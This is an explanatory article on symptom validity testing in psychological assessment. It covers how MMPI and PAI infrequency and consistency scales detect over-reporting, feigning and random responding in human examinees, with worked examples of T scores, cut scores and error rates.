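# Symptom validity testing and the detection of distorted self-report

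## What distorted self-report is and how a test can notice it

In psychological assessment, symptom validity testing checks whether a person's account of their own symptoms is credible. Clinical psychologists use it before they diagnose or treat someone. Forensic psychologists, who examine people for courts, insurers and benefit agencies, use it when the account may affect a payment or a criminal sentence. The tools are structured interviews, scales built into long questionnaires, and memory tests so easy that even people with brain damage do fairly well.

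*Experts' Failure to Consider the Negative Predictive Power of Symptom Validity Tests* (Niesten, Merckelbach and colleagues, 2022) presents a case written for an experiment on clinical judgment. A 55-year-old man's car was in a rear-end collision with a truck fifteen months ago, and he spent several days in hospital. He reports that since then he has concentrated badly, often felt nauseous, lost his temper and been unable to handle several tasks at once. He is on sick leave and is suing the truck driver. A psychologist who has to decide whether post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) explains the complaints gives him a set of questionnaires, and he says he does not feel like completing a test battery again.

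A psychologist cannot see poor concentration or a nightmare. Schroeder and Martin (2022) point out in *Validity Assessment in Clinical Settings* that blood values, brain scans and electrical recordings hardly depend on how the patient behaves, but they do not measure cognitive and emotional states. To assess those states, the psychologist needs the patient's cooperation. If the psychologist takes a misleading account at face value, the patient may get the wrong diagnosis, drugs they do not need, or advice to stop driving.

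Experience with patients does not solve the problem. Niesten and colleagues recount a study in which six actors simulated PTSD at a treatment facility. At first, the clinicians noticed nothing. After the researchers told them that some patients were simulating, they identified only 50% of the actors and mistook 57% of the genuine patients for simulators.

### Kinds of distortion

*Over-reporting* means describing more or worse problems than one has, and *under-reporting* means denying or playing down problems one has, whatever the reason. In both cases the person has read the questions and skewed the answers. In the *Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-3 (MMPI-3) Technical Manual*, Ben-Porath and Tellegen (2020) separate both from responding that has little to do with what the items ask, such as leaving items blank, answering at random, or giving the same answer down the page. Responding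 this way can come from boredom, poor reading, or a language problem. *Acquiescence* is a tendency to answer "true" or "agree" whatever the item is.

*Feigning* is narrower than over-reporting and means deliberately fabricating or exaggerating symptoms. *Malingering* is narrower still and means feigning for an *external incentive*, which is something outside the sick role, such as money, medication, leave from duty or a lighter sentence. If the man in the truck case ticks every complaint on the list because he is miserable and frightened, he is over-reporting. If he invents nightmares, he is feigning, and if he invents them to get the settlement, he is malingering. Each narrower term requires a further claim about his state of mind, which the answer sheet alone seldom supports.

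Sweet, Heilbronner and colleagues (2021), in *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment*, write that to call someone a malingerer, an examiner must infer that the incentive drives the behaviour. Outside legal settings, they write, an invalid result more often has another cause, such as hostility to being tested or a disorder in which distress appears as physical symptoms. They add that calling someone a malingerer does not settle whether the person is also ill. A claimant could have real PTSD and also malinger.

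### Reported symptoms and test performance

A person being assessed can distort the results by reporting symptoms they do not have or by deliberately doing badly on a memory test. A *symptom validity test* (SVT) measures whether reported symptoms are credible. A *performance validity test* (PVT) measures whether scores on ability tests reflect the person's real ability. Either can be a separate test or an *embedded scale*, which is scored from items or tasks in a test that serves another purpose. This usage dates from a 2012 paper by the neuropsychologist Glenn Larrabee. Before that, "symptom validity test" covered both kinds, and some researchers, including Niesten and colleagues, still use it that way.

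Schroeder and Martin cite a study of people seeking compensation in which invalid responding explained roughly half of the variance in cognitive test scores. Education explained 11% and abnormal brain scans less than 1%.

People who fail one kind of validity test often fail the other, but far from always. Whiteside, Basso and colleagues (2025), in *Innovations in Performance and Symptom Validity Assessment*, a workshop for neuropsychologists, report that among 553 patients, scores on one scale of exaggerated cognitive complaints accounted for about 11% of the variance in a well-known memory PVT. Three over-reporting scales together accounted for 18% of the variance among psychiatric patients but 1% among people with attention or learning disorders. Basso also fitted models to the scores of 82 inpatients with mood disorders and found that a model with two separate constructs did better than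 a model with one. He calls the relation between them trivial, but a sample of 82 is too small to support that claim, and *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample at Diagnostic Evaluation* reviews other studies that found weak to moderate correlations. Still, nobody in this literature treats one kind of test as a substitute for the other.

### Improbable answers

These tests compare an examinee's answers with other people's, because the psychologist doesn't know the true answers. Test developers collect answers from a group they have reason to think is honest, identify the patterns that are rare in that group, and count how many of those patterns a new examinee produces. Basso proposes defining SVTs as measures of improbable symptom reporting and PVTs as measures of improbable cognitive performance. The proposal is modest, and I think it is right because it leaves out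 motive.

On questionnaires, psychologists look for three patterns (the items here are invented).

- Inconsistency: a person marks "true" both for "I sleep well most nights" and for "I can hardly remember my last good night's sleep".
- Implausible pathology: a person claims many symptoms that even severely ill patients seldom report, or combinations of them that hardly ever occur.
- Implausible virtue: a person claims never to have told a lie, felt envy or lost patience with anyone.

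One such answer means very little, because honest people misread items and a few of them do have strange symptoms or unusually virtuous habits. The evidence of distortion is the number of such answers a person gives.

### The T score

To judge whether a count is high, psychologists convert it into a *T score*, which rescales the raw score so that the reference group has mean 50 and standard deviation 10:

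T = 50 + 10 × (x − M) / SD

Here x is the examinee's raw score, and M and SD are the mean and standard deviation of the reference group. If the reference group averages 10 on an ordinary depression scale, with a standard deviation of 5, a raw score of 17 gives T = 64, which is elevated but not unusual in a clinic.

An *infrequency scale* counts the items an examinee endorses that almost nobody in the reference group endorses. If the group averages 1 with a standard deviation of 1.2, and an examinee endorses 8, he is again seven points above the mean, but now T = 50 + 10 × 7 / 1.2, or about 108.

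The difference comes from the standard deviation, which is the denominator in a T score. If items are independent, an item that a fraction p of people endorse adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the total. Twenty items with p = 0.05 therefore give a total with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of just under 1. Symptoms tend to occur together in real people, which raises the standard deviation a little, to 1.2. Because nearly everyone scores close to zero on rare items, each further endorsement adds about 8 T points, compared with 2 on the depression scale.

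The distribution of scores is badly skewed, so a normal curve understates how often a score as high as T = 108 occurs. The normal curve implies about one in several hundred million people. With twenty independent items, each endorsed by 5% of people, about three in a million would endorse eight or more. That is already a thousand times more often than the normal curve implies, and correlated symptoms raise the figure further. Skew also makes T scores hard to compare between scales. Ben-Porath and Tellegen describe a correction, the uniform T score, which gives the same T the same percentile on different clinical scales, but validity scales keep the plain formula.

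The choice of reference group matters even more than the shape of the curve. Suppose psychiatric inpatients honestly endorse each of the twenty items 20% of the time. About 3 in 100 inpatients would then endorse eight or more items, which is nearly impossible for a healthy person. Eight endorsements would still give a T score of 108, because the T score is computed against the general public.

Examiners have made this error with real patients. Basso describes a study in which 17 people with a form of Alzheimer's disease that begins in the forties or fifties, confirmed by biological markers, took PVTs. Half of them failed a standard memory PVT, and clinicians had earlier diagnosed a quarter of them as malingering.

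### Cut scores and errors

At some point the psychologist has to turn a score into a decision. The *cut score* is the score at or beyond which a test counts as failed. Suppose honest examinees average T = 58 on an over-reporting scale and feigning examinees average 85, with a standard deviation of 15 in each group. The *effect size d*, the difference between two group means in standard deviations, is 27 / 15 = 1.8. With a cut score of 77 and 100 people in each group, the result looks roughly like this:

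| | Feigning | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Fails (T of 77 or more) | 70 | 10 |
| Passes (T below 77) | 30 | 90 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of distorting respondents whom the test flags, here 70%. *Specificity* is the share of honest respondents whom the test passes, here 90%. Moving the cut score raises one and lowers the other. At T = 65, the test would flag about 91 of the 100 feigners but also about 32 honest people. Only a larger d improves both. With d = 1 and the cut score set to pass 90% of honest people, sensitivity falls to about 39%. Clinicians who knew about the actors and relied on unaided judgment had a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 43%, so they flagged genuine patients slightly more often than impostors.

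Test developers conventionally set specificity first and accept whatever sensitivity remains, because calling an injured person a fraud does harm. Sweet and colleagues give the usual specificity target for performance validity tests (PVTs) as 90% or better, measured in people with real and significant impairment.

How much sensitivity remains depends heavily on the items. Whiteside and colleagues include data from Ryan Schroeder on the PTSD Checklist, on which patients rate twenty genuine PTSD symptoms from 0 to 4. Schroeder tested whether the total score could detect over-reporting in former military contractors who were claiming compensation. Specificity reached 90% only at a cut score of 63 out of 80, where sensitivity was 47%. People with severe PTSD also score high on a list of real symptoms, which is a good reason to ask about improbable ones.

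(How likely it is that a person who fails is really distorting is a separate quantity, and depends on how common distortion is in the setting.)

The man in the truck case passes both tests. He scores 14 on the Structured Inventory of Malingered Symptomatology, a list of atypical symptoms on which scores above 16 suggest exaggeration, and 87 on an easy word-recognition test on which scores below 85 suggest underperformance. Niesten and colleagues gave 93 clinical psychologists either this case or a similar one about an asylum seeker and revealed the results one at a time. The psychologists' average suspicion stayed near 50 on a 100-point scale, and the researchers conclude that experts do not know what to do with a passing result.

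I would not rely on that average, because it combines ratings of how likely feigning is and how confident the psychologist feels. A psychologist who became quite sure that the man was honest would also score about 50. The other measure is more informative. Averaged over the steps, 64% of the psychologists would have mentioned feigning, or possible feigning, in their report, though many added that they were unsure.

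### The questionnaires and the order of reading

Most of the scales in this field were developed within one questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). It is a long list of first-person statements about symptoms, beliefs and habits, which the test taker marks true or false. It has included validity scales since Starke Hathaway, a psychologist, and J. C. McKinley, a neurologist, published it in 1943. Their reference group consisted mainly of visitors to the University of Minnesota Hospital, mostly rural people with an average of eight years of schooling. The MMPI-2 followed in 1989, with 567 items and a national sample of 2,600 adults. A shorter "restructured form", the MMPI-2-RF, came out in 2008 with 338 items, and the MMPI-3 came out in 2020 with a new sample of 1,620.

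The main alternative is psychologist Leslie Morey's Personality Assessment Inventory (PAI), which offers four answers, from "false" to "very true", instead of two. It has its own scales for inconsistent answers, an implausibly bad impression and an implausibly good one.

On either test, the psychologist reads the validity scales before the clinical scales, which measure things like depression or disordered thinking. The validity scales come first because, according to Ben-Porath and Tellegen, a test taker who has not read, understood and accurately answered the statements may produce scores that nobody can interpret. A depression score of T = 80 could then reflect depression, a wish to look depressed, or random answers.

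Random or fixed answering can look like over-reporting or under-reporting, so the psychologist checks consistency before the other validity scales. On the infrequency scale described above, someone who answers the twenty items by tossing a coin will endorse about ten of them, for a T score of 125. That is higher than the 108 of the examinee who claimed eight rare symptoms, even though the coin-tosser was not reporting symptoms. On the original MMPI scale for implausible virtue, every item counted towards the score when marked "false", so a person who marked every item "false" got the highest possible score. Once the psychologist has ruled out blank, random and fixed answering, they look at over-reporting and under-reporting, and only then at the symptoms.

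## Infrequency scales on the MMPI

A psychologist reading an MMPI checks for blank, random and fixed answers, then turns to the over-reporting scales. The oldest is F, short for "infrequency". The later infrequency scales exist mainly because of a fault in F.

### How the F scale works

In 1946 Hathaway and another psychologist, Paul Meehl, considered several ways for a questionnaire to detect distorted answers. According to the textbook chapter *The Evolution of the MMPI, MMPI-2, and MMPI-2-RF*, one was to offer flattering answers that would almost certainly be untrue. The F scale is a variant that offers strange answers instead.

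1. The developers gave their statements to the reference group of hospital visitors, 724 people in all. They excluded only people who were under a doctor's care.
2. They counted how many people answered "true" and how many answered "false" to each statement. If fewer than about 10% gave one of the two answers, that answer was rare enough to score.
3. They put together 64 such statements on varied subjects, so that no single experience or interest would lead a person to give many rare answers. Invented examples are "Strangers move my furniture while I sleep", "Soap and coffee smell the same to me" and "Parents should not have to feed their children".
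4. A test taker gets one point for each rare answer. The psychologist converts the total to a T score and compares it with a cut score.

Several of the original F items did not meet the criterion that fewer than 10% of respondents give the scored answer, and the number of such items differed between men and women. The MMPI-2 corrected this and has 60 F items.

The method relies on feigners reporting symptoms that real patients rarely have. *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) explains that people inventing an illness are unlikely to know which symptoms are common among patients and which are very rare, so they claim both.

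Honest patients can score high on the infrequency scale, as people who exaggerate do, because the reference group was mostly healthy. Early users noticed high scores among withdrawn, eccentric people and very pessimistic people. Meehl and Hathaway hoped that the scale for implausible virtue would distinguish these groups from people who were exaggerating.

### What genuine patients score

Rogers and colleagues measured the size of the problem by pooling MMPI-2 studies, 65 of feigning and 11 of patients with known diagnoses, according to their abstract. Most of the feigning studies used a *simulation design*, which compares people told to feign with people told to answer honestly.

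Simulators scored 4.05 standard deviations above honest healthy people on the F scale, but only 2.21 above honest patients. Much of the first gap is the difference between ill and well people. Rogers and colleagues also cite evidence that a quarter of patients in clinical samples endorse 15 or more F items.

The average T scores below come from their pooled data, with standard deviations in brackets. Fb and Fp are later scales, which the next two parts explain.

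| Group | F | Fb | Fp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive impairment | 62 (17) | 68 (22) | 50 (8) |
| Depression | 72 (22) | 82 (24) | 60 (17) |
| Schizophrenia | 80 (23) | 79 (24) | 67 (20) |
| PTSD | 86 (22) | 92 (25) | 69 (21) |
| All genuine patients | 66 (19) | 71 (22) | 60 (19) |
| Feigners | 108 (24) | 108 (26) | 86 (25) |

The average PTSD patient scores 86 on F, and about one in six would score above 108, the average for feigners. When researchers compared people asked to feign a specific disorder with patients who had it, the two groups' average F scores differed by 3.00 standard deviations for schizophrenia but only 1.18 for PTSD.

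The PTSD scores may reflect experiences that are part of the disorder and that healthy people seldom report. Or some of the "genuine" patients may have been feigning, since most researchers recruited whoever was available and did not screen them. These data are not enough to tell which explanation is right, and Rogers and colleagues leave the question open.

They also conclude that a patient's diagnosis affects the feigning scales much more than a lawsuit does, with average differences of 1.31 and 0.43 standard deviations. The 1.31 is unreliable because it averages five scales, and for two of them the figure is identical to the result of one study in which everyone was suing. For F, Fb and Fp alone, the averages are about 0.36 for diagnosis and 0.42 for litigation. Part of the spread in the table may therefore reflect where researchers found their patients, as well as the patients' diagnoses.

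### Two early additions

All the F items fall in the first 361 questions of the MMPI-2. A person could answer those carefully and then change their approach, so the developers added Fb ("back infrequency"), a scale of 40 items from later in the booklet. They again chose answers that were rare in the general public, so genuine patients score high on Fb, even more so than on F. Those with PTSD average T = 92. Acquiescence alone can also produce a high score, because 37 of the 40 items count towards the scale when answered "true". Rogers and colleagues suggest that patients' attention may falter towards the end of a long test, and they advise against using Fb routinely.

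The psychologist Harrison Gough tried to improve F with the F-K index, which is the raw score on F minus the raw score on K, a 30-item scale of defensiveness. The idea is that someone faking an illness reports many rare symptoms and is less guarded than most people, and both raise the index.

The index separates simulators from patients quite well (d = 1.98), but researchers have proposed cut scores from −8 to 32, so an examinee with an index of 12 would fail by some and pass by others. K does not help distinguish feigners from genuine PTSD patients, the hardest group to separate from them, because both groups average T = 38 on K.

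### Changing the reference group

A more direct fix is to use items that patients rarely endorse. In *An MMPI-2 Infrequent Response Scale for Use With Psychopathological Populations*, Arbisi and Ben-Porath (1995) identified 27 items that both psychiatric inpatients and the MMPI-2's general sample seldom endorsed. These items became the Infrequency-Psychopathology scale, or Fp. To take an invented example, an item about hearing a voice would work poorly because many people with schizophrenia hear voices, but an item about hearing a voice only on Tuesdays might work better.

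The premise has held up fairly well. *Evaluating Item Endorsement Rates for the MMPI-2-RF F-r and Fp-r Scales* (2017) examined the 21-item revised Fp scale in 438 psychiatric inpatients whom courts had found not guilty by reason of insanity. Twenty of the items had endorsement rates of 20% or less, and 14 had rates below 10%. The patients endorsed items on the revised F scale more often. The remaining Fp item had an endorsement rate of 24% in the whole sample but 43% among Hispanic or Latino patients, so an answer that is rare among patients in general can evidently be common in one community.

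The researchers chose these patients because they had no known reason to exaggerate. But people held in a secure hospital may well have reason to seem healthier than they are. If so, the items would look rarer than they are among patients with nothing at stake.

Fp also varies less with diagnosis than F does. Rogers and colleagues found that diagnostic groups in the same study differed by an average of 0.53 standard deviations on F and 0.27 on Fp. This advantage does not hold for every pair of diagnoses. *Characteristics of the MMPI-2 F(p) Scale as a Function of Diagnosis*, a second study by Arbisi and Ben-Porath, examined 308 male inpatients. The depression and PTSD groups differed by 0.48 on F and 0.14 on Fp, but the depression and schizophrenia groups differed by 0.20 on F and 0.40 on Fp.

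Rogers and colleagues were surprised to find that Fp separates simulators from patients less well than F does. The average d in their results is 1.90 for Fp and 2.21 for F. (Their abstract gives 2.02 for Fp, which is still lower.) Simulators, like patients, give fewer of the rarest answers, so both groups score lower on Fp.

What Fp changes is who gets flagged by mistake. Rogers and colleagues calculated the cut score that would pass 98% of all genuine patients, which is T = 105 on F and T = 98 on Fp. Applying a normal curve to the averages in the table gives a rough idea of what happens at those cut scores:

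| Share scoring above the cut | F above 105 | Fp above 98 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine PTSD patients | 19% | 8% |
| Genuine schizophrenia patients | 14% | 6% |
| Feigners | 55% | 32% |

The percentages are approximate because the scores are skewed and the groups come from partly different studies. They still show that a psychologist who relies on Fp wrongly flags fewer than half as many PTSD patients but misses more feigners.

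Rogers and colleagues recommend Fp as the main MMPI-2 scale for feigning, largely because researchers agree more closely on its cut score. Proposed cut scores range from more than 4 to more than 9 raw points on Fp, and from more than 8 to more than 30 on F. For patients with PTSD or schizophrenia, Rogers and colleagues would use the top of the F range. They also warn against using the MMPI-2 as the only or main measure of feigning.

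### One profile, read twice

Suppose a woman takes the MMPI-2 after an armed robbery at the shop where she works. She says she has PTSD, her answers are consistent, and she scores T = 100 on F. Pooled averages suggest that a score near 100 is about equally common among PTSD patients and feigners. Her score differs greatly from those of the general public, but it barely helps to determine whether she is ill or feigning.

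If her Fp score is 57, she has reported many experiences that are unusual in the public but few that are unusual among psychiatric patients. A score of 57 is below the average for genuine PTSD, and scores near it are about twice as common among PTSD patients as among feigners. The psychologist can write that the high F score is consistent with severe distress and that the Fp score shows no sign of over-reporting. The psychologist can't conclude that she is honest, because someone who invented only nightmares, flashbacks and jumpiness, and reported nothing bizarre, could get the same two scores.

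Suppose instead that F is still 100 but Fp is 110. Only about 3% of PTSD patients would score that high, and scores near 110 are between three and four times as common among feigners. The psychologist can write that the examinee claims many experiences that even psychiatric inpatients rarely report, that PTSD alone is an unlikely explanation, and that her scores on the clinical scales probably overstate her problems. This finding of over-reporting does not establish that she did it deliberately or for money, and she may have PTSD as well.

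### Physical symptoms and the restructured form

The developers of the MMPI-2-RF kept F and Fp in revised versions, F-r and Fp-r, and added a scale for physical complaints. Tellegen and Ben-Porath (2008), in *MMPI-2-RF (Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory-2-Restructured Form) Technical Manual*, define each scale by its reference group. F-r counts answers that are rare in the general population, Fp-r counts answers that are rare in psychiatric populations, and the new scale, Fs, counts physical complaints that are rare among medical patients. Back pain would be useless on Fs because so many medical patients have it. A claim that one's teeth go numb at the sound of music would suit it better. (The form has two further over-reporting scales, FBS-r and RBS, for doubtful physical and cognitive complaints.)

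In *The Effectiveness of the MMPI-2-RF in Detecting Feigned Mental Disorders*, Sharf, Rogers and colleagues (2017) pooled 30 studies and found that the Infrequent Somatic Responses scale (Fs) separated people feigning medical complaints from honest respondents with a d of 1.23. But its cut scores flagged 74% of people feigning mental disorders and only 43% of those feigning medical complaints. A high Fs score is therefore a sign of over-reporting in general, and psychologists should not take it as evidence that physical complaints in particular are false.

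Sharf and colleagues also found that some genuine patients still scored high on F-r. Those with major depression, or with disorders in which distress appears as physical symptoms, averaged above T = 80. Fp-r did better, with effect sizes above 0.90 for distinguishing feigned from genuine mental disorder.

Ingram and Ternes (2016), in *The detection of content-based invalid responding*, pooled 25 studies and found a d of 1.43 for Fp-r, higher than the other estimate of 0.9. Of the five over-reporting scales, Fp-r had the largest effect and FBS-r the smallest, at 1.08. If a psychologist sets the Fp-r cut score to pass 90% of honest people, it will flag about 35% of feigners if d is 0.9 and about 56% if d is 1.43.

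Part of the disagreement may come from method. Ingram and Ternes used a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary between studies, while Sharf and colleagues used a fixed-effect model, which assumes it is the same in every study. *The MMPI-2-RF over-reporting scales in clinical practice*, a later conference poster by Ingram, Parkman and colleagues, calls the fixed-effect assumption inappropriate. That criticism seems fair, given how much these scores vary with diagnosis and setting. The poster also criticises both papers for mixing simulators with real examinees.

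The poster included only studies of real examinees and excluded people whom researchers had classed as merely probable feigners. Even the definite feigners tended to score below the recommended cut scores. Ingram and Ternes had already noticed that the scores of honest and feigning groups are closer together than the traditional cut scores suggest. A person who scores above the cut is likely to be over-reporting, according to the poster, but many feigners score below it. Lowering the cut score would flag more feigners, but also many more honest people, because scores vary so widely within both groups.

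According to the poster, these studies are also a poor test of Fp-r, the best of these scales, because it is meant to detect exaggerated mental illness and most of the real examinees were disability claimants or people in lawsuits. *Assessing Symptom Validity in Psychological Injury Evaluations* (2020), a review of the MMPI-2-RF and the PAI, concludes that both tests are sound but warns that the risk of wrongly identifying over-reporting is greater than usual when someone is suing over a psychological injury.

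### The MMPI-3

The current version keeps the same set of over-reporting scales, and early results resemble those for its predecessor. In one simulation, researchers told 163 undergraduates to feign mental health symptoms as if claiming compensation, and compared them with 657 students and 223 community mental health patients who answered under the standard instructions. The feigning students scored higher than the patients by 1.29 standard deviations on Fp, 1.11 on RBS and 1.05 on F.

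These differences are smaller than those Rogers and colleagues found on the MMPI-2. At an effect size of 1.29, a cut score that passes 90% of patients flags about half of the feigners. The feigning students also scored higher than the patients on most clinical scales, and the students' scores were less closely related to other measures of the same problems.

Holmes, Whitman and colleagues (2024), in *Do MMPI-3 Validity Scale Findings Generalize to Concurrently Administered Measures?*, studied 665 people who were claiming disability benefits and so, unlike students pretending to want compensation, had something to gain. They used the MMPI-3 validity scales to sort them into 276 over-reporters, 100 under-reporters and 289 people with unremarkable scores. They then compared the groups on other questionnaires, some with their own validity scales, and on cognitive tests and PVTs.

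The over-reporters described more symptoms on the other questionnaires and failed more of the validity checks there. They also did worse on the cognitive tests and the PVTs. The under-reporters played down their symptoms on the other questionnaires too, but on cognitive tests they performed much like the group with unremarkable scores. Holmes and colleagues conclude that psychologists can use the MMPI-3 to identify possible distortion on a questionnaire that has no validity scales.

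The extra symptoms on other questionnaires are weak evidence, because very ill people would report more symptoms everywhere. The PVT results are stronger evidence, because most ill people can pass those tests. The study shows that the measures agree, but it can't show how often they are right, because the researchers had no independent way of knowing who was distorting. Two of its four authors, Ben-Porath and Roger Gervais, also worked on the MMPI-3 technical manual.

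Other researchers have begun to test the scales under different conditions. *MMPI-3 References by Topic* (2025), from the test's distributor, Pearson, lists 15 papers under validity scales. They include comparisons of in-person and video testing, a simulation with "sophisticated" feigners, and a study of disability claimants who over-report and under-report on the same test.

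## Paired-item scales for random and yes-saying answers

An infrequency scale compares an examinee's answers with other people's, so a high score can come from someone who claims rare symptoms or from someone who has stopped reading the items. Paired-item scales instead measure consistency, using pairs of items that cover the same thing in different words. The psychologist counts how often the examinee's answers to a pair contradict each other.

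The MMPI has had two paired-item scales since 1989. The Variable Response Inconsistency scale (VRIN) is meant to detect random answers, and the True Response Inconsistency scale (TRIN) is meant to detect yes-saying, or acquiescence, and its opposite, no-saying. Ben-Porath and Tellegen trace both to scales that Tellegen had written for the Multidimensional Personality Questionnaire.

### Choosing and scoring the pairs

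The developers of the MMPI-2 found the pairs by correlating all 567 items with one another. They kept strongly correlated pairs in which some combination of answers was contradictory in content.

On a later form for adolescents, the contradictory combination also had to be much rarer than chance would predict. Suppose half of all people mark "true" for "I love a crowded party" and 40% mark "true" for "Crowded parties wear me out" (both items are invented). If the answers were unrelated, 20% of people would mark "true" for both. If only 4% do, the pair meets the requirement.

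The VRIN score is the number of item pairs with contradictory answers. Two answers are contradictory if they differ on items with similar content or match on items with opposite content.

TRIN uses only pairs with opposite content. The MMPI-2 has 23 of them. Fourteen count when the person answers "true" to both items, and nine count when the person answers "false" to both:

TRIN raw score = (true-true pairs) − (false-false pairs) + 9

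Adding 9 keeps the score from falling below zero. Someone who marks everything "true" scores 23, and someone who marks everything "false" scores 0. Someone who answers by tossing a coin gives each combination on about a quarter of the pairs, for a score of 3.5 − 2.25 + 9, or about 10. This is near the middle of the range, so TRIN misses random answers. Because both extremes are suspect, psychologists convert T scores below 50 to scores the same distance above 50 and add a letter for the direction. A T score of 30 becomes 70F, where F stands for "false".

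VRIN can miss yes-saying. *Psychometric Functioning of the MMPI-A Restructured Form* (Pitta, 2016) describes how the restructured forms separate the two scales completely. The revised VRIN-r uses only pairs of similar items, and TRIN-r uses only pairs of opposite items. Someone who marks every item "true" therefore gets a perfect score of zero on VRIN-r.

The MMPI-3 adds a third scale, Combined Response Inconsistency (CRIN). The restructured adolescent form already had this scale in 2016, although Pearson's MMPI-3 brochure, *A New Norm*, lists it as new. On the adolescent form, CRIN counts contradictions on all 40 pairs from the other two scales, 27 from VRIN-r and 13 from TRIN-r.

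CRIN is useful when people change how they answer partway through the test. If someone marks "true" for the first half and "false" for the second, the true-true and false-false pairs cancel out on TRIN, but CRIN adds them together. Cardellio, Hansen and colleagues, in *An Examination of the Impact of Mixed Variable & Fixed Non-Content-Based Invalid Responding*, compared the three scales on simulated MMPI-3 results with "true", "false" and random answers in different thirds of the test.

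### An example with 50 pairs

Take an invented scale with 50 pairs, on which any contradiction scores a point.

| Respondent | Expected contradictions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully, slips on 5% of pairs | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Answers at random for half the form | 19 | 3.4 |
| Answers at random throughout | 25 | 3.5 |

A random responder has an even chance of contradicting himself on each pair, so he does so on about 25.

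The half-random responder scores higher than one might expect because a single random answer leaves a pair's agreement to chance. If the two items of each pair are spread independently over the form, about a quarter of the pairs will have both items in the half he read carefully. The other three quarters, about 37.5 pairs, each contain at least one random answer and produce about 19 contradictions. Slips on the rest add less than one. If the two items were always adjacent, he would contradict himself on only about 14 pairs.

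A cut score of 10 would separate the careful reader from the other two almost perfectly. Real scales do much worse.

### Replacing real answers with random ones

Researchers can test these scales by replacing a known share of the answers in completed questionnaires with random or fixed ones, then scoring the questionnaires again. This way, they don't have to guess who was careless.

Pitta did this by computer with the answers of more than 1,200 adolescents from the general population. She compared the original adolescent form, the MMPI-A, with its shorter restructured version. The table shows the percentage of questionnaires that reached T = 80, the usual cut score for an invalid result.

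| Answers replaced | VRIN, random (50 pairs) | VRIN-r, random (27 pairs) | TRIN, "true" (24 pairs) | TRIN-r, "true" (13 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.9 | 25.4 | 21.0 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 6.4 | 78.1 | 59.1 |
| 70% | 21.5 | 12.9 | 99.4 | 92.5 |
| 100% | 36.7 | 20.9 | 100 | 100 |

Yes-saying is easy to detect because a person who always answers "true" gives contradictory answers on every pair scored for two "true" answers. Random answers are harder to detect because they contradict each other only by chance, and the VRIN-r scale misses four out of five questionnaires answered entirely at random.

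The 50-pair example helps to explain why. In that example, both ways of contradicting oneself on a pair scored a point, but on the real scales often only one of the four possible combinations of answers does. If that is true of every pair on the MMPI-A's VRIN, a random responder averages 12.5 points instead of 25. Honest adolescents' scores also vary more than those of the careful reader in the example. On the same assumption, Pitta's averages imply that honest adolescents score about 4 points, with a standard deviation of about 3 for girls and nearly 4 for boys. T = 80 is three standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 13 points for girls and 15 for boys, so many random questionnaires fall below it.

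This also explains why VRIN flagged 49% of the girls' fully random questionnaires but only 24% of the boys'. The random answers were no different, but the MMPI-A has separate norms for each sex.

A lower cut score would help VRIN-r detect random answers. Lowering it from T = 70 to T = 65 raises the share of fully random questionnaires flagged from 55% to 74%, and the share of original questionnaires flagged from 2.7% to 5.5%. Researchers disagree about where to set the cut score, and Pitta cites one study of adolescents in which a cut score of T = 61 on the original VRIN identified 95% of random responders.

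The adult MMPI-2 does better. Pitta cites a study by Paolo and Ryan in which VRIN flagged 87% of random questionnaires and passed 97% of patients at the usual cut score of 13 raw points. The detection rate is nearly what chance would predict. The scale has 67 scored combinations, and a random responder should produce about a quarter of them, or 17, which is above the cut score.

Partly random answers are still hard to detect in adults. In another study that Pitta reviews, by Clark and Gironda, people began honestly and then switched to random answers. VRIN detected 80% of the cases only when more than 400 of the 567 answers were random. In *Detection of Random Responding on the MMPI-2* (1991), 180 students switched to random answers after 100 to 500 items. VRIN was sensitive to the change, but so were F and its counterpart for the back of the booklet, and psychologists might otherwise read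 high scores on those two scales as signs of over-reporting.

### Why consistency comes before infrequency

Pearson's *MMPI-3 Interpretation Worksheet* (2019) lists blank answers, CRIN, VRIN and TRIN before the over-reporting scales. Burchett, Dragon and colleagues, in *'False Feigners'*, tested what happens when a psychologist skips those first checks. They took four samples of MMPI-2-RF results, removed the people who had responded invalidly, and inserted increasing amounts of random, "true" or "false" answers.

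The insertions distorted four of the five over-reporting scales (F-r, Fp-r, Fs and RBS, but not FBS-r) and one scale of implausible virtue. The most vulnerable scales were short, used rarely endorsed items, most of which counted when marked "true", and needed only a small share of those items for a high score. Rarely endorsed items are therefore sensitive to carelessness for the same reason they are good evidence of over-reporting, which is that few people normally endorse them.

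Screening with VRIN-r and TRIN-r removed most of the invalid results. Among the people who remained, Fp-r and Fs still misclassified a small but meaningful percentage as over-reporters. Burchett and colleagues advise caution with both scales when inconsistency is moderate.

On the twenty-item infrequency scale from the first section, for example, someone who answers 70% of the form at random will endorse about seven of the rare items, for a T score of about 103. Psychologists often treat T = 100 on Fp-r as definite over-reporting. In Pitta's study, only 13% of questionnaires with that much random answering reached the cut score on VRIN-r. A bored examinee could easily pass the consistency check and look like a feigner, at least on the adolescent form. The adult MMPI-2-RF has about twice as many pairs, which should reduce the risk.

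A psychologist should therefore not treat responses with a VRIN score of T = 79 as clearly valid. Pitta recommends interpreting T scores from 70 to 79 cautiously, and a moderate VRIN score combined with a high infrequency score calls for particular care.

### The PAI's two scales

The PAI also has a scale of paired items, Inconsistency (ICN), but its four answer options allow two answers to contradict each other to different degrees. Answers score from 0 for "false" to 3 for "very true". For each of ten pairs, the psychologist takes the difference between the two answers, after reversing one of them if the items have opposite content, and then adds up the differences. Marking "very true" and "mainly true" for two similar items adds one point, and marking "very true" and "false" adds three. Random answers differ by an average of 1.25 points per pair, for a total of about 12.5 out of 30.

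Ten pairs are not many, and a fixed answer produces no difference on pairs with similar content. The PAI's Infrequency scale (INF) helps make up for this. It has eight items that nearly everyone answers in the same way, half with "false" and half with "very true". Invented examples are "My favourite meal is candle wax" and "I would rather be well than ill". Someone who marks all eight "very true" or all eight "false" gets four completely wrong. Random answers produce a similar total, about 12 out of 24.

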